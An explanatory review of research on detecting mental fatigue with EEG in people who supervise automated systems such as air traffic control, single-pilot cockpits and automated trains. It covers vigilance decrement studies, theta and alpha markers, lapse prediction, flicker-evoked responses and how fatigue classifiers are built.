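# EEG Detection of Mental Fatigue in People Who Supervise Automated Systems

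## Why a supervisor's fatigue matters and what EEG measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For decades researchers have tried to use it to detect mental fatigue, the temporary weariness and loss of alertness caused by prolonged task demands. They are particularly interested in pilots, air traffic controllers and train drivers, because automation increasingly does the routine part of these jobs and leaves people to monitor it. They may do very little for hours and then have to understand a problem and take over quickly. A tired supervisor may miss an event that requires them to intervene. An EEG system that detected fatigue early enough could prompt a break, a handover to a colleague or a change in how much the automation does.

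### From acting to watching

Human-factors researchers call the new job supervisory control. The operator monitors an automated system for deviations and takes over when necessary.

An air traffic controller today gathers radar and flight-plan information, decides what speed, heading and altitude each aircraft should hold, and gets the pilots to comply. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019), Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues simulated what the job may become in the coming decades. A planning program worked out the order of arrivals and issued commands such as "descend" and "reduce" on time. The controller watched the traffic and stepped in only for conflicts and emergencies, which the researchers made very rare.

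Airline pilots may also come to supervise automated systems alone. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, describe a scheme in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests for longer than current practice allows. In a more radical scheme, a single pilot supervises the aircraft's systems from take-off to landing. The lone pilot remains responsible for spotting anomalies, with no colleague to cross-check.

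Engineers grade railway automation from 0, where the driver runs the train on sight, to 4, where the train runs unattended. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues explain in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) that at grade 2 the train accelerates and brakes itself. The driver works the doors, watches the system and intervenes when something unexpected happens.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of what can go wrong in such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually including emergencies. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be good at manual control, yet has to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs more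 skill than usual. The operator may also lack current knowledge of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to act at once has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor effectively. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

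Researchers now describe a supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing, and cannot readily take over, as out of the loop. Di Flumeri and colleagues list several contributors: lower vigilance, too much trust in the system, a poorer grasp of the situation, and the loss of manual and cognitive skills. Only some of these are related to fatigue. A rested pilot can have poor manual skills or be wrong about which mode the autopilot is in, and even a flawless fatigue detector would miss both problems. Hamann and colleagues point out that overload, sudden stress and startle can also put a pilot out of the loop.

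### The vigilance decrement

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from experiments prompted by missed radar signals in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay were missing the blips that marked German submarines, and they missed more the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, treats his work as the first systematic laboratory study of vigilance.

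Mackworth simplified the radar operator's job to watching a clock with one hand. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one equal step each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

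The National Academies review reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, then declined more gradually. This is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals or respond more slowly as a monitoring task goes on. The drop is smaller than the collapse Bainbridge's wording suggests, but it matters because the rare signal may be a submarine or two aircraft on converging paths.

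The break restored performance completely. Mackworth also had some participants wait for instructions by telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when a single message urging them to try harder came after an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, classify the call as an interruption, like the rest break, and note that Mackworth found no benefit from merely urging people to be especially attentive.

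Researchers later found the same decline repeatedly in the laboratory. It was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In 1978 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also reported it in a task closer to real work. In that study, 52 people each spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display for changes in the text beside 16 targets. There were ten changes in each half hour, and people took longer to notice them as the session went on.

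The effect is not universal. The National Academies review describes complex displays, with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear, on which people missed signals throughout but showed little or no decline over several hours. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity to the critical signs held steady. They add that the familiar curve, in which performance falls steeply and then levels off, describes group averages and seldom fits an individual. One critic, Peter Hancock, calls the decrement a product of the laboratory, where people are forced to keep watch over something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars and military surveillance operators show similar declines. That seems enough reason to think the decrement also occurs outside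 the laboratory, though it doesn't establish how large it is there.

A missed signal also has more than one possible cause. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether a faint signal was present, distinguishes an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence that signals typically produce and the evidence that background events typically produce, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. Observers may miss more signals because d′ has fallen, which makes signals harder to tell from background events, or because the criterion has risen, which also reduces false alarms. They may also stop attending for a while and report nothing, however strong the evidence.

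Klein and Feltmate find that a stricter criterion often accompanies the decrement, while the evidence for lost sensitivity is disputed. This is partly because participants in most vigilance experiments make very few false alarms to begin with. That number can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like lower sensitivity in the calculation. This complicates attempts to detect the decrement from brain activity, because a controller who has become slow to believe in a conflict after learning that conflicts almost never happen may not be tired.

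Psychologists also disagree about why attention fails. Resource accounts hold that watching for rare signals is hard work that drains a limited mental capacity. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 review, supports this with ultrasound studies of blood flow in the brain and evidence that vigilance tasks lower people's engagement and raise their distress, especially when the task is harder. Underload accounts attribute the failure to monotony. With too little to do, people drift into their own thoughts, and they often perform better when experimenters make the task more engaging. Motivational accounts hold that people weigh, mostly without awareness, the benefit of continuing against the benefit of doing something else. The evidence includes findings that rewards improve performance, though only briefly. Another proposal is that capacity stays constant but people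 gradually lose control over where they direct it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance fell under both low and high cognitive load but not under moderate load. This result would reconcile some of these views, but it does not always replicate. Klein and Feltmate expect that several explanations are true at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

### Fatigue, sleepiness, workload and wandering thoughts

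Mental fatigue is a state of the person, whereas the vigilance decrement is a change in behavior. Researchers have no agreed definition of mental fatigue, but much of the transport literature follows the ergonomist Etienne Grandjean, who in 1979 described it as a state between full alertness and sleep, with weariness, reduced alertness and a reluctance to continue. It comes from the demands of a task over time, and a break relieves it.

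Those demands can differ in kind. A controller who handles heavy traffic by hand all afternoon develops active fatigue from constantly adjusting and deciding. The driver of a self-braking train is more likely to suffer passive fatigue, which comes from long, monotonous monitoring with little to do. Bosch and colleagues cite simulator studies of automated driving that linked passive fatigue to wandering thoughts, slower responses to unexpected hazards and more collisions. They also cite a railway study in which operators reported less workload but more fatigue from the task at grade 2 than at grade 3, probably because of the monotony.

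Sleepiness is the drive to fall asleep. Lost sleep and the time of day cause it, so a controller on a night shift may be sleepy in the first minute, before the task has tired them. Drowsiness can come and go within seconds, whereas mental fatigue builds up slowly, but in practice the two overlap. Kunasegaran, Ismail and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* that passive fatigue can make people sleepy without the usual signs such as yawning, so a manager who relies on looking at the staff may miss it.

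Mental workload is how much of a person's processing capacity a task takes up at a given moment. It can double in a minute when a storm closes a runway, even if the controller is fully rested. Workload that stays high for long enough produces fatigue, and workload that stays very low can too, as the train driver example shows. Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to one's own thoughts. It becomes more common as a monotonous task goes on, but rested people do it too.

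These distinctions determine how a safety system should respond after raising an alarm. One possible response is adaptive automation, which gives tasks to the operator or takes them back depending on the operator's measured state. A few manual tasks may help a controller with too little to do become involved with the traffic again, but they would worsen the exhaustion of a controller who has been handling heavy traffic. A task might make a sleepy pilot more alert, but the pilot would still need sleep. An interruption may be enough for someone whose thoughts have wandered. A detector that shows only that something is wrong with the operator therefore leaves the hardest part of the decision, choosing the right response, unresolved.

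### What the electrodes pick up

EEG electrodes record changing voltages on the scalp, typically tens of millionths of a volt. These voltages come mainly from pyramidal neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. One neuron produces far too little current to detect, but pyramidal neurons lie roughly parallel, so when thousands are active together, their currents add up to a signal that an electrode can detect through the skull. The skull and scalp blur this signal, so an electrode gives only a rough idea of where in the brain the activity arose.

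The best laboratory systems use many electrodes with conductive gel and take a long time to fit. Portable systems have 32 or 16 electrodes, or fewer. Some work without gel, which makes them quicker and less messy to fit but, as Hamann and colleagues note, often makes the signal noisier. Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, head movements, vibration and nearby electronics also produce voltages, called artefacts. Those from blinks and muscles tend to increase as people tire, so a careless analyst might mistake them for changes in brain activity.

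Most fatigue research looks at rhythms in the signal. Suppose the equipment measures the voltage at one electrode 250 times a second. Two seconds of recording then give 500 numbers, x₀ to x₄₉₉. A calculation called the Fourier transform rewrites this irregular line as a sum of regular waves that complete one cycle in the two seconds, two cycles, three cycles and so on. A wave with k cycles in two seconds has a frequency of k/2 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Apart from a scaling constant, its power is

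P(k) = | Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/500) |²

where the sum runs over all 500 samples. In words, the formula measures how closely the recording matches a wave of that frequency. To get power in a band, the analyst adds up neighbouring values. Theta power, from 4 to 8 Hz, is the sum of P(k) for k from 8 to 15. Alpha power, from 8 to 13 Hz, takes k from 16 to 25, and beta power, from 13 to 30 Hz, takes k from 26 to 60. Two seconds of EEG have become three numbers.

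Three values computed from two seconds of EEG vary a lot, so practical systems average over longer stretches. Di Flumeri and colleagues describe an early adaptive system that switched between modes of automation according to an "engagement index", a ratio of band powers that rose with beta activity and fell with alpha and theta. It used the latest 40 seconds of recording and recalculated every 2 seconds. Averaging steadies the index but delays its response to a sudden change in the operator, because the window still contains mostly older data at first.

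As vigilance falls, theta and alpha power generally rise, by amounts that depend heavily on the task and the person. The direction of the change is not quite settled, as Kunasegaran and colleagues cite work in which alpha power fell in some regions at the back of the brain after tiring mental tasks. Workload, stress and drowsiness also change these rhythms.

The other common approach is to measure the brain's response to a particular event. When an alarm sounds, the cortex responds within a fraction of a second, but the response is usually too small to see in the ongoing EEG. If the same sound occurs many times, researchers can align the recordings to the start of each sound and average them. Averaging tends to reduce activity unrelated to the sound by the square root of the number of repetitions, so 36 repetitions cut it to about a sixth. This leaves an event-related potential, a short series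 of peaks and troughs. A smaller peak suggests that the person paid less attention to the event, and a later one suggests slower processing.

The method needs repeated events at precisely known times, and few occur during a supervisor's working day. Researchers can add sounds or flashes, but the operator then has to tolerate them.

### The case for measuring the brain

Watching how well someone works is a simpler way to detect fatigue than EEG, and it may be enough in a busy manual job, but a supervisor produces very little work to watch. If an operator faces one abnormal event per shift and misses 10 percent of them when alert and 20 percent when fatigued, that averages two misses against four over 20 shifts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each miss is also a failure that the monitoring was meant to prevent. Di Flumeri and colleagues make the same objection to using performance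 to trigger adaptive automation, because a measurable decline comes "after the fact", when the operator is already impaired. Software that monitors a pilot's control inputs can flag an illogical action, but it has little data during hours when the pilot touches nothing.

Railways have long tried to counter this by making the driver operate a dead-man's pedal or press a button at intervals to confirm that somebody is awake. But drivers learn to respond by habit. Bosch and colleagues cite experiments and observations on working railways in which drivers kept answering such devices correctly after their vigilance and grasp of the situation had declined. Bainbridge saw the same problem with the operators' logs.

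Another way to detect fatigue is to ask supervisors how tired they feel. A rating scale costs almost nothing, and because fatigue is partly a feeling, their own reports are important evidence. But asking during a watch interrupts it and may temporarily relieve the fatigue, as Mackworth's telephone call suggests, while asking afterwards is too late. People also judge their own mental state poorly, according to Kunasegaran and colleagues, and may have reasons not to answer truthfully. One pilot may notice that another has gone quiet, but a pilot working alone may not notice their own fatigue.

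EEG records cortical activity directly and continuously, with millisecond resolution, and does not require operators to do anything or report how they feel. Eye cameras and heart monitors also record continuously, so EEG is worth adding only if it reveals fatigue earlier than they do or better distinguishes it from workload and sleepiness. EEG rhythms are not specific to fatigue, which makes it less likely that they will distinguish it better. Whether EEG reveals fatigue earlier has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks such as Mackworth's clock. Hamann and colleagues warn against applying results from such tasks to real cockpits without testing them there.

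## Laboratory experiments on EEG markers of fatigue during monitoring

An EEG fatigue warning needs a marker, a measurable feature of the signal that changes as people tire. Theta and alpha power are the leading candidates. The best-known estimate of their change comes from *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity* (Tran, Craig and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis that pooled 21 studies of healthy adults doing mentally tiring tasks. Theta power rose by g = 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.60) and alpha power by g = 0.85 (0.47 to 1.43). Beta power and delta power, which covers the slowest waves, below about 4 Hz, changed less.

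The quantity g lets researchers combine studies that used different equipment and units. It is the difference between the fatigued and alert averages, divided by the standard deviation of the readings:

g = J × (mean when fatigued − mean when alert) / standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small studies to exaggerate effects. If theta power averages 10 units in alert people, with a standard deviation of 2, a g of 1.03 means that it averages about 12 units in fatigued people. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.8 or more a large effect.

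Even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap between alert and fatigued readings. If both follow bell curves of the same width, and the average fatigued reading is higher than about 85 percent of the alert ones, a threshold halfway between the two averages would still misclassify about 30 percent of the readings in each state. Comparing each person's readings with their own rested baseline should reduce these errors, because some of the spread comes from lasting differences between individuals.

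Tran and colleagues found large theta increases at the front, center and back of the head, and moderate alpha increases at the center and back. They recommended theta as the main marker of mental fatigue and alpha as a second one, to allow for individual differences.

### Why controlled experiments find less

In a later review, *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025) found a much less consistent pattern. They included only randomized experiments that compared a tiring task with a milder activity, most often watching a video. Their 72 studies included ten sets of EEG results, from 144 participants. Some experiments found more theta at the front of the head after the tiring task, one found it only further back, and others found no change. Most found no difference in alpha between the tiring task and the milder activity, but two found increases and another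 found a decrease at one electrode at the back of the head.

Goodman and colleagues suggest that differences in setting may explain the disagreement. Sixteen of Tran's 21 studies involved real or simulated driving or flying, whereas Goodman's review excluded simulations in favor of simple cognitive tasks. Only one study appears in both reviews. A long drive may cause passive fatigue, while an hour of difficult puzzles may cause active fatigue, and the two may affect the EEG differently.

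Smith and colleagues gave people three tiring tasks and a control video. In the psychomotor vigilance task, people wait for a signal that comes at random intervals and press a button as fast as they can. The other two tasks required more thought. One involved naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Theta activity at the front of the head rose above its level during the video only in the psychomotor vigilance task, which is the closest of the three to monitoring.

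However, the two reviews also differ in the kinds of studies they included and in how they summarized the results. Most of Tran's studies compared people before and after a task, with no control activity, so any change that comes from sitting still for an hour counts as fatigue. In the Smith experiment, delta power at the front of the head increased over time even while people watched the video. Two of Tran's studies also deprived people of sleep. Goodman and colleagues listed which experiments had found a statistically significant change in EEG, rather than averaging the results. With about 14 people in each dataset, an experiment could easily miss a moderate change, so a real but modest rise in theta could produce mixed results like these.

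The setting is a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet separated it from the others. A direct test would compare Tran's 16 driving and flying studies with the other five. A better test would have the same people drive and do desk tasks, with a control activity for each. Driving is closer to a supervisor's job than color naming is, which is a reason to give the driving studies more weight. But long drives also make people sleepy, and theta and alpha have since failed to track fatigue reliably on real trains.

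Results also depend on whether EEG power is calculated in absolute or relative terms. In *The impact of mental fatigue on brain activity*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave 20 young men a series of mental arithmetic tasks and recorded their EEG both at rest and while they worked. Absolute power in each band barely changed, but relative power, a band's share of the total, changed much more. A band's share can grow even when its own power stays the same. For example, if theta contributes 10 units out of 50 and alpha then falls by 10, theta's share rises from 20 to 25 percent.

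Li and colleagues also divided alpha into lower (8–10 Hz) and upper (10–13 Hz) bands. At rest, relative power rose with fatigue in the lower band and fell in the upper, so the changes could have cancelled out if alpha had been treated as one band. During the task, lower alpha rose again, but upper alpha showed no reliable change. Across five bands, five regions plus the whole head, two states and two ways of calculating power, the experiment allowed 120 comparisons, of which about six would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The researchers corrected for this in their analysis of relative power. Still, two laboratories could easily tire people in the same way and report different markers.

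### Slow changes over a watch

Few of these experiments involved anything like supervision. *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* (Bodala, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer. Twelve students watched a simulated factory and had to press a key when an intruder in military uniform appeared, once every 60 to 90 seconds. After 15 monotonous minutes, simulated rain began to obscure the scene for three minutes at a time.

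Theta along the middle of the forehead fell as vigilance declined, which is the opposite of Tran's result. When the rain made the task harder, theta rose again, and people spotted the intruder in an average of 3.7 seconds, down from 4.6. Bodala and colleagues interpret this theta as a sign of engagement, and cite work in which it was stronger when people played video games than when they watched a dull animation. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat theta as an early sign of sleepiness. Both could be right, in which case theta would fall in a bored operator who stops trying and rise in one who is becoming drowsy. A supervisor on a long, quiet watch may well stop trying and become drowsy at the same time.

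Researchers have tried to get around this by combining frequency bands. *Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices* (Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews, 2012) compared two such combinations. The Task Load Index divides theta at the front of the head by alpha further back. The Engagement Index, which controlled the early adaptive system described above, divides beta by the sum of alpha and theta. More theta therefore raises the Task Load Index and lowers the Engagement Index.

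Suppose theta and alpha both start at 10 units and beta at 8. The Task Load Index is 1.0 and the Engagement Index is 0.40. If theta rises to 12 and alpha to 15, both indices fall, to 0.80 and 0.30. But if theta rises to 12 and alpha stays at 10, the Task Load Index rises to 1.2 while the Engagement Index falls to 0.36. An engineer would then conclude from the first index that the operator was working harder and from the second that the operator was losing focus.

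Kamzanova and colleagues also tested five EEG measures in a larger experiment to find out which best follow the vigilance decrement (*Use of EEG Workload Indices for Diagnostic Monitoring of Vigilance Decrement*, 2014). They assigned 92 people to a vigilance task with or without cues that lightened the workload. According to a companion paper, *EEG Indices of Task Engagement*, the Task Load Index and lower alpha power changed in much the same way as the number of correct detections. Over four successive periods of the task, the index fell and lower alpha power rose.

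The cues had the reverse effect, raising the Task Load Index and reducing lower alpha. The index was therefore higher when the task was easier. It seems to have tracked how well people were keeping up with the task, which is closer to what a safety system needs to measure, but the index's name could mislead anyone using it to judge whether an operator had too much to do.

With 92 participants, this study provides some of the stronger evidence that EEG can track the decrement, but its results are group averages over long periods. Detections and EEG can both change steadily over a session without predicting when a particular person will miss a particular signal.

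### The seconds before a missed signal

To study individual misses, researchers compare the EEG recorded before missed targets with the EEG recorded before detected ones. O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues (2009), in *Uncovering the Neural Signature of Lapsing Attention*, designed a task that produces many lapses. A checkered square usually changed its pattern every 0.8 seconds. The targets were occasional patterns that stayed for 1.12 seconds, and participants had to press a button when they noticed one. Everyone had to catch every target in a short practice session, so that later misses would reflect failing attention rather than poor eyesight. The 21 people in the final analysis did ten blocks of about three minutes each and caught 64 percent of the targets.

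Alpha power over the back of the head climbed before misses but stayed level before hits, and the difference began about 20 seconds before the target. Each new pattern normally produced a P3, a positive peak in the event-related potential roughly 300 milliseconds after an event, which researchers associate with attention. This peak became smaller three or four seconds before a miss. Theta did not reliably distinguish misses from hits.

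The 20-second figure is tentative. The overall difference in alpha was statistically significant, but O'Connell and colleagues used a looser threshold of p < 0.1, which they described as exploratory, to estimate when it began. Targets also appeared about every nine seconds on average, so the 20 seconds before a miss usually included one or two earlier targets. If misses come in runs, some of the early alpha may reflect a lapse that had already begun. The curves are also averages over more than 40 targets of each kind per person, and in a single 20-second recording the rise may be impossible to distinguish from alpha's normal fluctuations.

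Martel and colleagues (2014), in *EEG predictors of covert vigilant attention*, found a similar sequence with a version of Mackworth's clock. Twelve people followed a pointer moving round a circle of 42 dots without looking directly at it, and pressed a button when it jumped. Alpha began to build up about 10 seconds before a missed jump, and the P3 shrank over the last five seconds. The pointer's regular ticks supplied the repeated events needed for a P3. Over the session, participants detected fewer jumps, responded more slowly and reported growing sleepiness, so drowsiness may partly explain the changes before a miss.

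Signs of an approaching error also appear in other tasks. Hamann and colleagues cite an experiment in which another peak, the N2, shrank over several trials before people made errors, and one in which alpha predicted mistakes in color naming.

An average EEG peak can shrink because individual responses weaken or because their timing varies more. Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability* that the timing of cortical responses becomes less consistent as people keep paying attention. When researchers average responses that arrive at slightly different moments, the peaks don't line up, so the average is flatter even if each response is as strong as before. Either change could be a useful warning sign, but they point to different failures in the brain.

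A newer method measures how much information about the task the EEG contains. Lowe, Woolgar and colleagues (2026), in *Using EEG to detect lapses in sustained attention to moving stimuli*, had 25 people monitor moving objects. They trained a program to estimate, from the pattern of voltages across the scalp, how long an object would take to reach a critical point. Its estimates were less accurate before people missed a target, presumably because their brains were tracking the object less closely. The researchers used this drop in accuracy to predict errors on individual trials.

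The method comes from *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a 2021 study using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. It predicted misses a little over a second before the response was due, and it worked on people whose data were not used to set the decision threshold. The approach is attractive for monitoring aircraft because it measures whether the operator is following the traffic rather than how tired they are. But someone has to specify what the operator should be tracking, which is simple with a few dots on a screen and much harder in a control room. A second's notice might be enough to repeat an alert, but not to hand over to a colleague.

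Lapses and the slow decline over a watch may also be separate problems, so a system built to detect one may miss the other. In O'Connell's experiment, performance fell within each three-minute block but showed no significant decline across the ten blocks, presumably because people rested in between. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports no significant correlation between how steeply people's performance fell and how often their minds wandered (r = −0.21, p = 0.064). A weak link could still exist, but a steep decline evidently doesn't always come with frequent mind-wandering.

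### Measuring attention with a flicker

Alpha activity rises and falls for many reasons, so some researchers use a flickering light to add a signal of their own. If the light flickers 14 times a second, the visual cortex responds at the same rate. This flicker-evoked response, or steady-state visual evoked potential, appears in the EEG as a narrow peak at 14 Hz, with smaller peaks at multiples of that frequency. Ladouce and Dehais (2024), in *Frequency tagging of spatial attention*, describe two possible explanations for it. Each flash may trigger a separate brief response, producing a regular series, or groups of neurons may adjust their firing to the rhythm of the light.

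Because the experimenter chooses the frequency, the response is easy to find. In the two-second recording used as an example earlier, 14 Hz corresponds to k = 28, and the analyst can compare P(28) with the values on either side:

signal-to-noise ratio = P(28) / average of neighboring values

A longer recording makes the response to the flicker stand out more clearly. Ten seconds of EEG give a spectrum with values 0.1 Hz apart, instead of 0.5 Hz apart for two seconds. The background activity then spreads over five times as many values, while the response stays in one.

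The brain's response to a flickering object grows when people pay attention to the object and shrinks when they ignore it. Hamann and colleagues give the example of two objects that flicker at 11 and 12 Hz. The relative size of the EEG peaks at those frequencies shows which object the person is attending to. Unlike a P3, this response could be measured even when nothing was happening on a supervisor's display.

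A visible flicker can be unpleasant, however, and can change the state it is meant to measure. In *Can Vigilance be Enhanced by Flashing Visual Stimuli?*, 12 people did the clock task with lights flashing around the edge of the screen at 4, 8 or 40 Hz. All three frequencies made the work feel more demanding, and the 40 Hz flashes also shortened reaction times. Ladouce and Dehais therefore tried barely visible flickers. From a single trial, they could tell whether someone was attending to the left or the right 81.1 percent of the time. With invisible flickers, this fell to 58 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

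In *EEG-based assessment of long-term vigilance and lapses of attention*, Ladouce, Torre Tresols and colleagues (2025) had sixteen people do a 45-minute clock-monitoring task twice, with and without a faint 14 Hz flicker over the display. The flicker-evoked response was weaker before lapses of attention. Theta at the front of the head and alpha further back did not reliably distinguish missed signals from detected ones. The flicker had no measurable effect on performance or on how participants experienced the task.

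These results conflict with the earlier ones. O'Connell's display also flickered, at 25 Hz, but the brain's response to the flicker was almost identical before hits and misses, at 1.857 and 1.858 microvolts. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. O'Connell's participants had to judge how long a bold pattern in the center of the screen lasted, and they could see it perfectly well while losing track of time. Weaker visual processing would matter more when the target is a visual event, such as a jump of the clock hand. O'Connell and colleagues suggested that the flicker response might change if people had to watch for a visual feature.

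The disagreement about alpha is harder to resolve, because Martel and Ladouce both used Mackworth's clock. Martel's participants followed the pointer out of the corner of their eye, which may have made alpha more informative. But the experiments had only 12 and 16 participants, so the disagreement could also be due to chance.

A flicker needs careful calibration. In *When Tagging Frequency Matters to Attention*, a flicker at 8.6 Hz produced a clearer response than one at 12 Hz in the same 27 people. Bekhtereva, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of EEG-vigilance regulation patterns on early perceptual processes*, found that the response grew over time in people whose alertness was unstable. If that holds in monitoring tasks, a strong response would not guarantee that the operator was alert. The flicker also measures attention to only one place, so a controller who turns to a second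 screen or talks to a colleague would produce a weak response while doing the job properly.

### Tired, overloaded or sleepy

A marker that changes reliably with fatigue can still be a poor sign of it if it changes just as reliably with something else. *EEG measures of cognitive workload*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 participants, found that theta power also rises when people work harder, by g = 0.68 (interval 0.41 to 0.95). Beta rose by 0.50, while alpha fell by 0.25. The studies varied considerably, and those with positive results may have been more likely to be published, so the true effects could be smaller.

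A high theta reading can come from a controller who is fatigued or from one who is concentrating hard on two converging aircraft. A system that relied on theta might therefore sound a fatigue alarm while the controller is trying to keep the aircraft apart.

Fatigue tends to raise alpha and workload tends to lower it, so alpha should in principle help tell them apart, but the effect of workload is small. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a g of 0.25 means that a cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 45 percent of readings, compared with 50 percent by chance. (The published interval runs from −0.45 to 0.04, but the abstract calls the effect significant, so the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign.) Also, when controllers are tired after hours of heavy traffic but still busy, fatigue may push alpha up while the work pushes it down, so alpha might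 look normal in those who most need relief.

Sleepiness is also hard to separate from mental fatigue. Van Klaren and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre restricted the sleep of 12 participants, then recorded EEG from electrodes around the ear after a day of office work. Alpha power rose, but the sleep loss, the day's work or both could have caused the increase. A pilot's employer would need to know which, because the remedies differ.

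Boredom also complicates most of the experiments, because long repetitive tasks are usually dull. *Neurophysiological Fluctuation Detects Mental Fatigue Prior to Subjective Awareness* describes an attempt to remove it by using a memory task that adapted to each person's ability, so that boredom and motivation stayed constant while people tired. Power in the faster rhythms, beta and gamma, then rose at the front and sides of the head. Fluctuations in gamma power revealed fatigue minutes before participants reported it.

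Such an early warning would justify an EEG system, and it came from different rhythms than the usual theta and alpha. This may mean that much of the familiar theta and alpha pattern comes from boredom or drowsiness. But muscle artefacts also appear in these bands, so any repeat of the experiment has to rule out people tensing their faces. A supervisor's fatigue also often comes from monotony, so a marker that works only when people stay interested could miss the fatigue that matters most in this job.

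### When alpha rises and performance holds

Alpha often rises over a session even in people who continue to perform well. In *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026) studied younger and older adults with a task in which people respond to frequent stimuli and hold back for rare ones. Alpha before each stimulus increased over time, as fatigue researchers would expect, but the increase didn't correlate with how tired people felt or with any decline in their performance. Differences in age, and probably in motivation, explained more.

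Ladouce's clock experiment suggests something similar. According to Hamann and colleagues, the flicker-evoked response stayed stable over the 45 minutes except when it dropped before lapses, whereas alpha and theta changed with time on the task. High alpha is not always a bad sign, since Dockree and several of O'Connell's other co-authors reported in 2007 that greater ongoing alpha, at about 10 Hz, went with better sustained attention.

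This drift can create a misleading link between EEG and performance. Kopčanová, Thut and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising time-on-task effects on oscillatory and aperiodic EEG components*, point out that researchers usually assume the two vary together from trial to trial. If alpha rises and responses slow over an hour, they will correlate because both change with time on task, even if alpha has no bearing on any individual response. A classifier trained to distinguish the first ten minutes of a session from the last could also score well by learning the drift.

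This objection applies only partly to O'Connell's result, because alpha rose before misses but stayed level before hits. A drift across the whole block should have appeared before both. The objection applies more strongly to the slower changes over a watch.

A rise in alpha while performance holds steady could still give a safety system early warning. People may compensate for fatigue by trying harder, so that the EEG changes before their work suffers. Alternatively, the brain may settle into a routine task with no loss of readiness, in which case an alarm based on alpha would go off falsely for anyone who monitored long enough.

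An experiment could separate alpha power from time on watch as predictors of missed signals by comparing people at the same point in a watch, such as the fortieth minute. If those whose alpha had risen most from their own baseline missed more signals over the next ten minutes, alpha would add information beyond elapsed time. If they did not, a timer that prompted a break every half hour would be just as informative and would not need electrodes.

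## How fatigue classifiers are built and how well they transfer

Theta and alpha readings overlap so much between alert and fatigued people that neither can reliably detect fatigue alone. Engineers therefore combine many measurements in a classifier, a program trained on labeled recordings to sort new EEG segments into states such as alert and fatigued. Some papers report accuracy above 90 percent, often from tests on people whose data also helped train the classifier. Accuracy can fall sharply on anyone else.

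### From voltages to an alarm

Researchers first clean the signal. Giorgi, Ronca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the time-on-task*, recorded professional drivers with eight wet-sponge electrodes, taking 125 readings a second. They filtered out 50 Hz interference from the mains supply and kept activity between 2 and 40 Hz. They used an algorithm to find blinks, cut the recording into one-second segments and discarded any segment in which the voltage exceeded ±200 microvolts, which removed about 3 percent of the data. Other laboratories use independent component analysis, which splits the recording into separate sources so that an analyst can subtract those that look like eye movements.

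The program then reduces each segment to a list of numbers, or features. These are usually band powers, and five bands at 64 electrodes give 320 features per segment. Each training segment also needs a label, the state the program should learn to recognize. Researchers take labels from elapsed time, people's own ratings, their performance or another physiological signal, such as how far their eyes have closed.

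One of the simplest classifiers is the linear discriminant, which adds up the features after giving each one a weight:

y = Σ wᵢfᵢ + b

Here fᵢ is a feature, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. A positive y means fatigued and a negative y means alert. If the features vary independently, each weight is the difference between the fatigued and alert averages, divided by the feature's variance. A feature therefore gets a large weight if it changes a lot with fatigue and little otherwise. The constant b makes y zero halfway between the fatigued and alert averages. When features rise and fall together, a fuller calculation avoids counting the same evidence twice.

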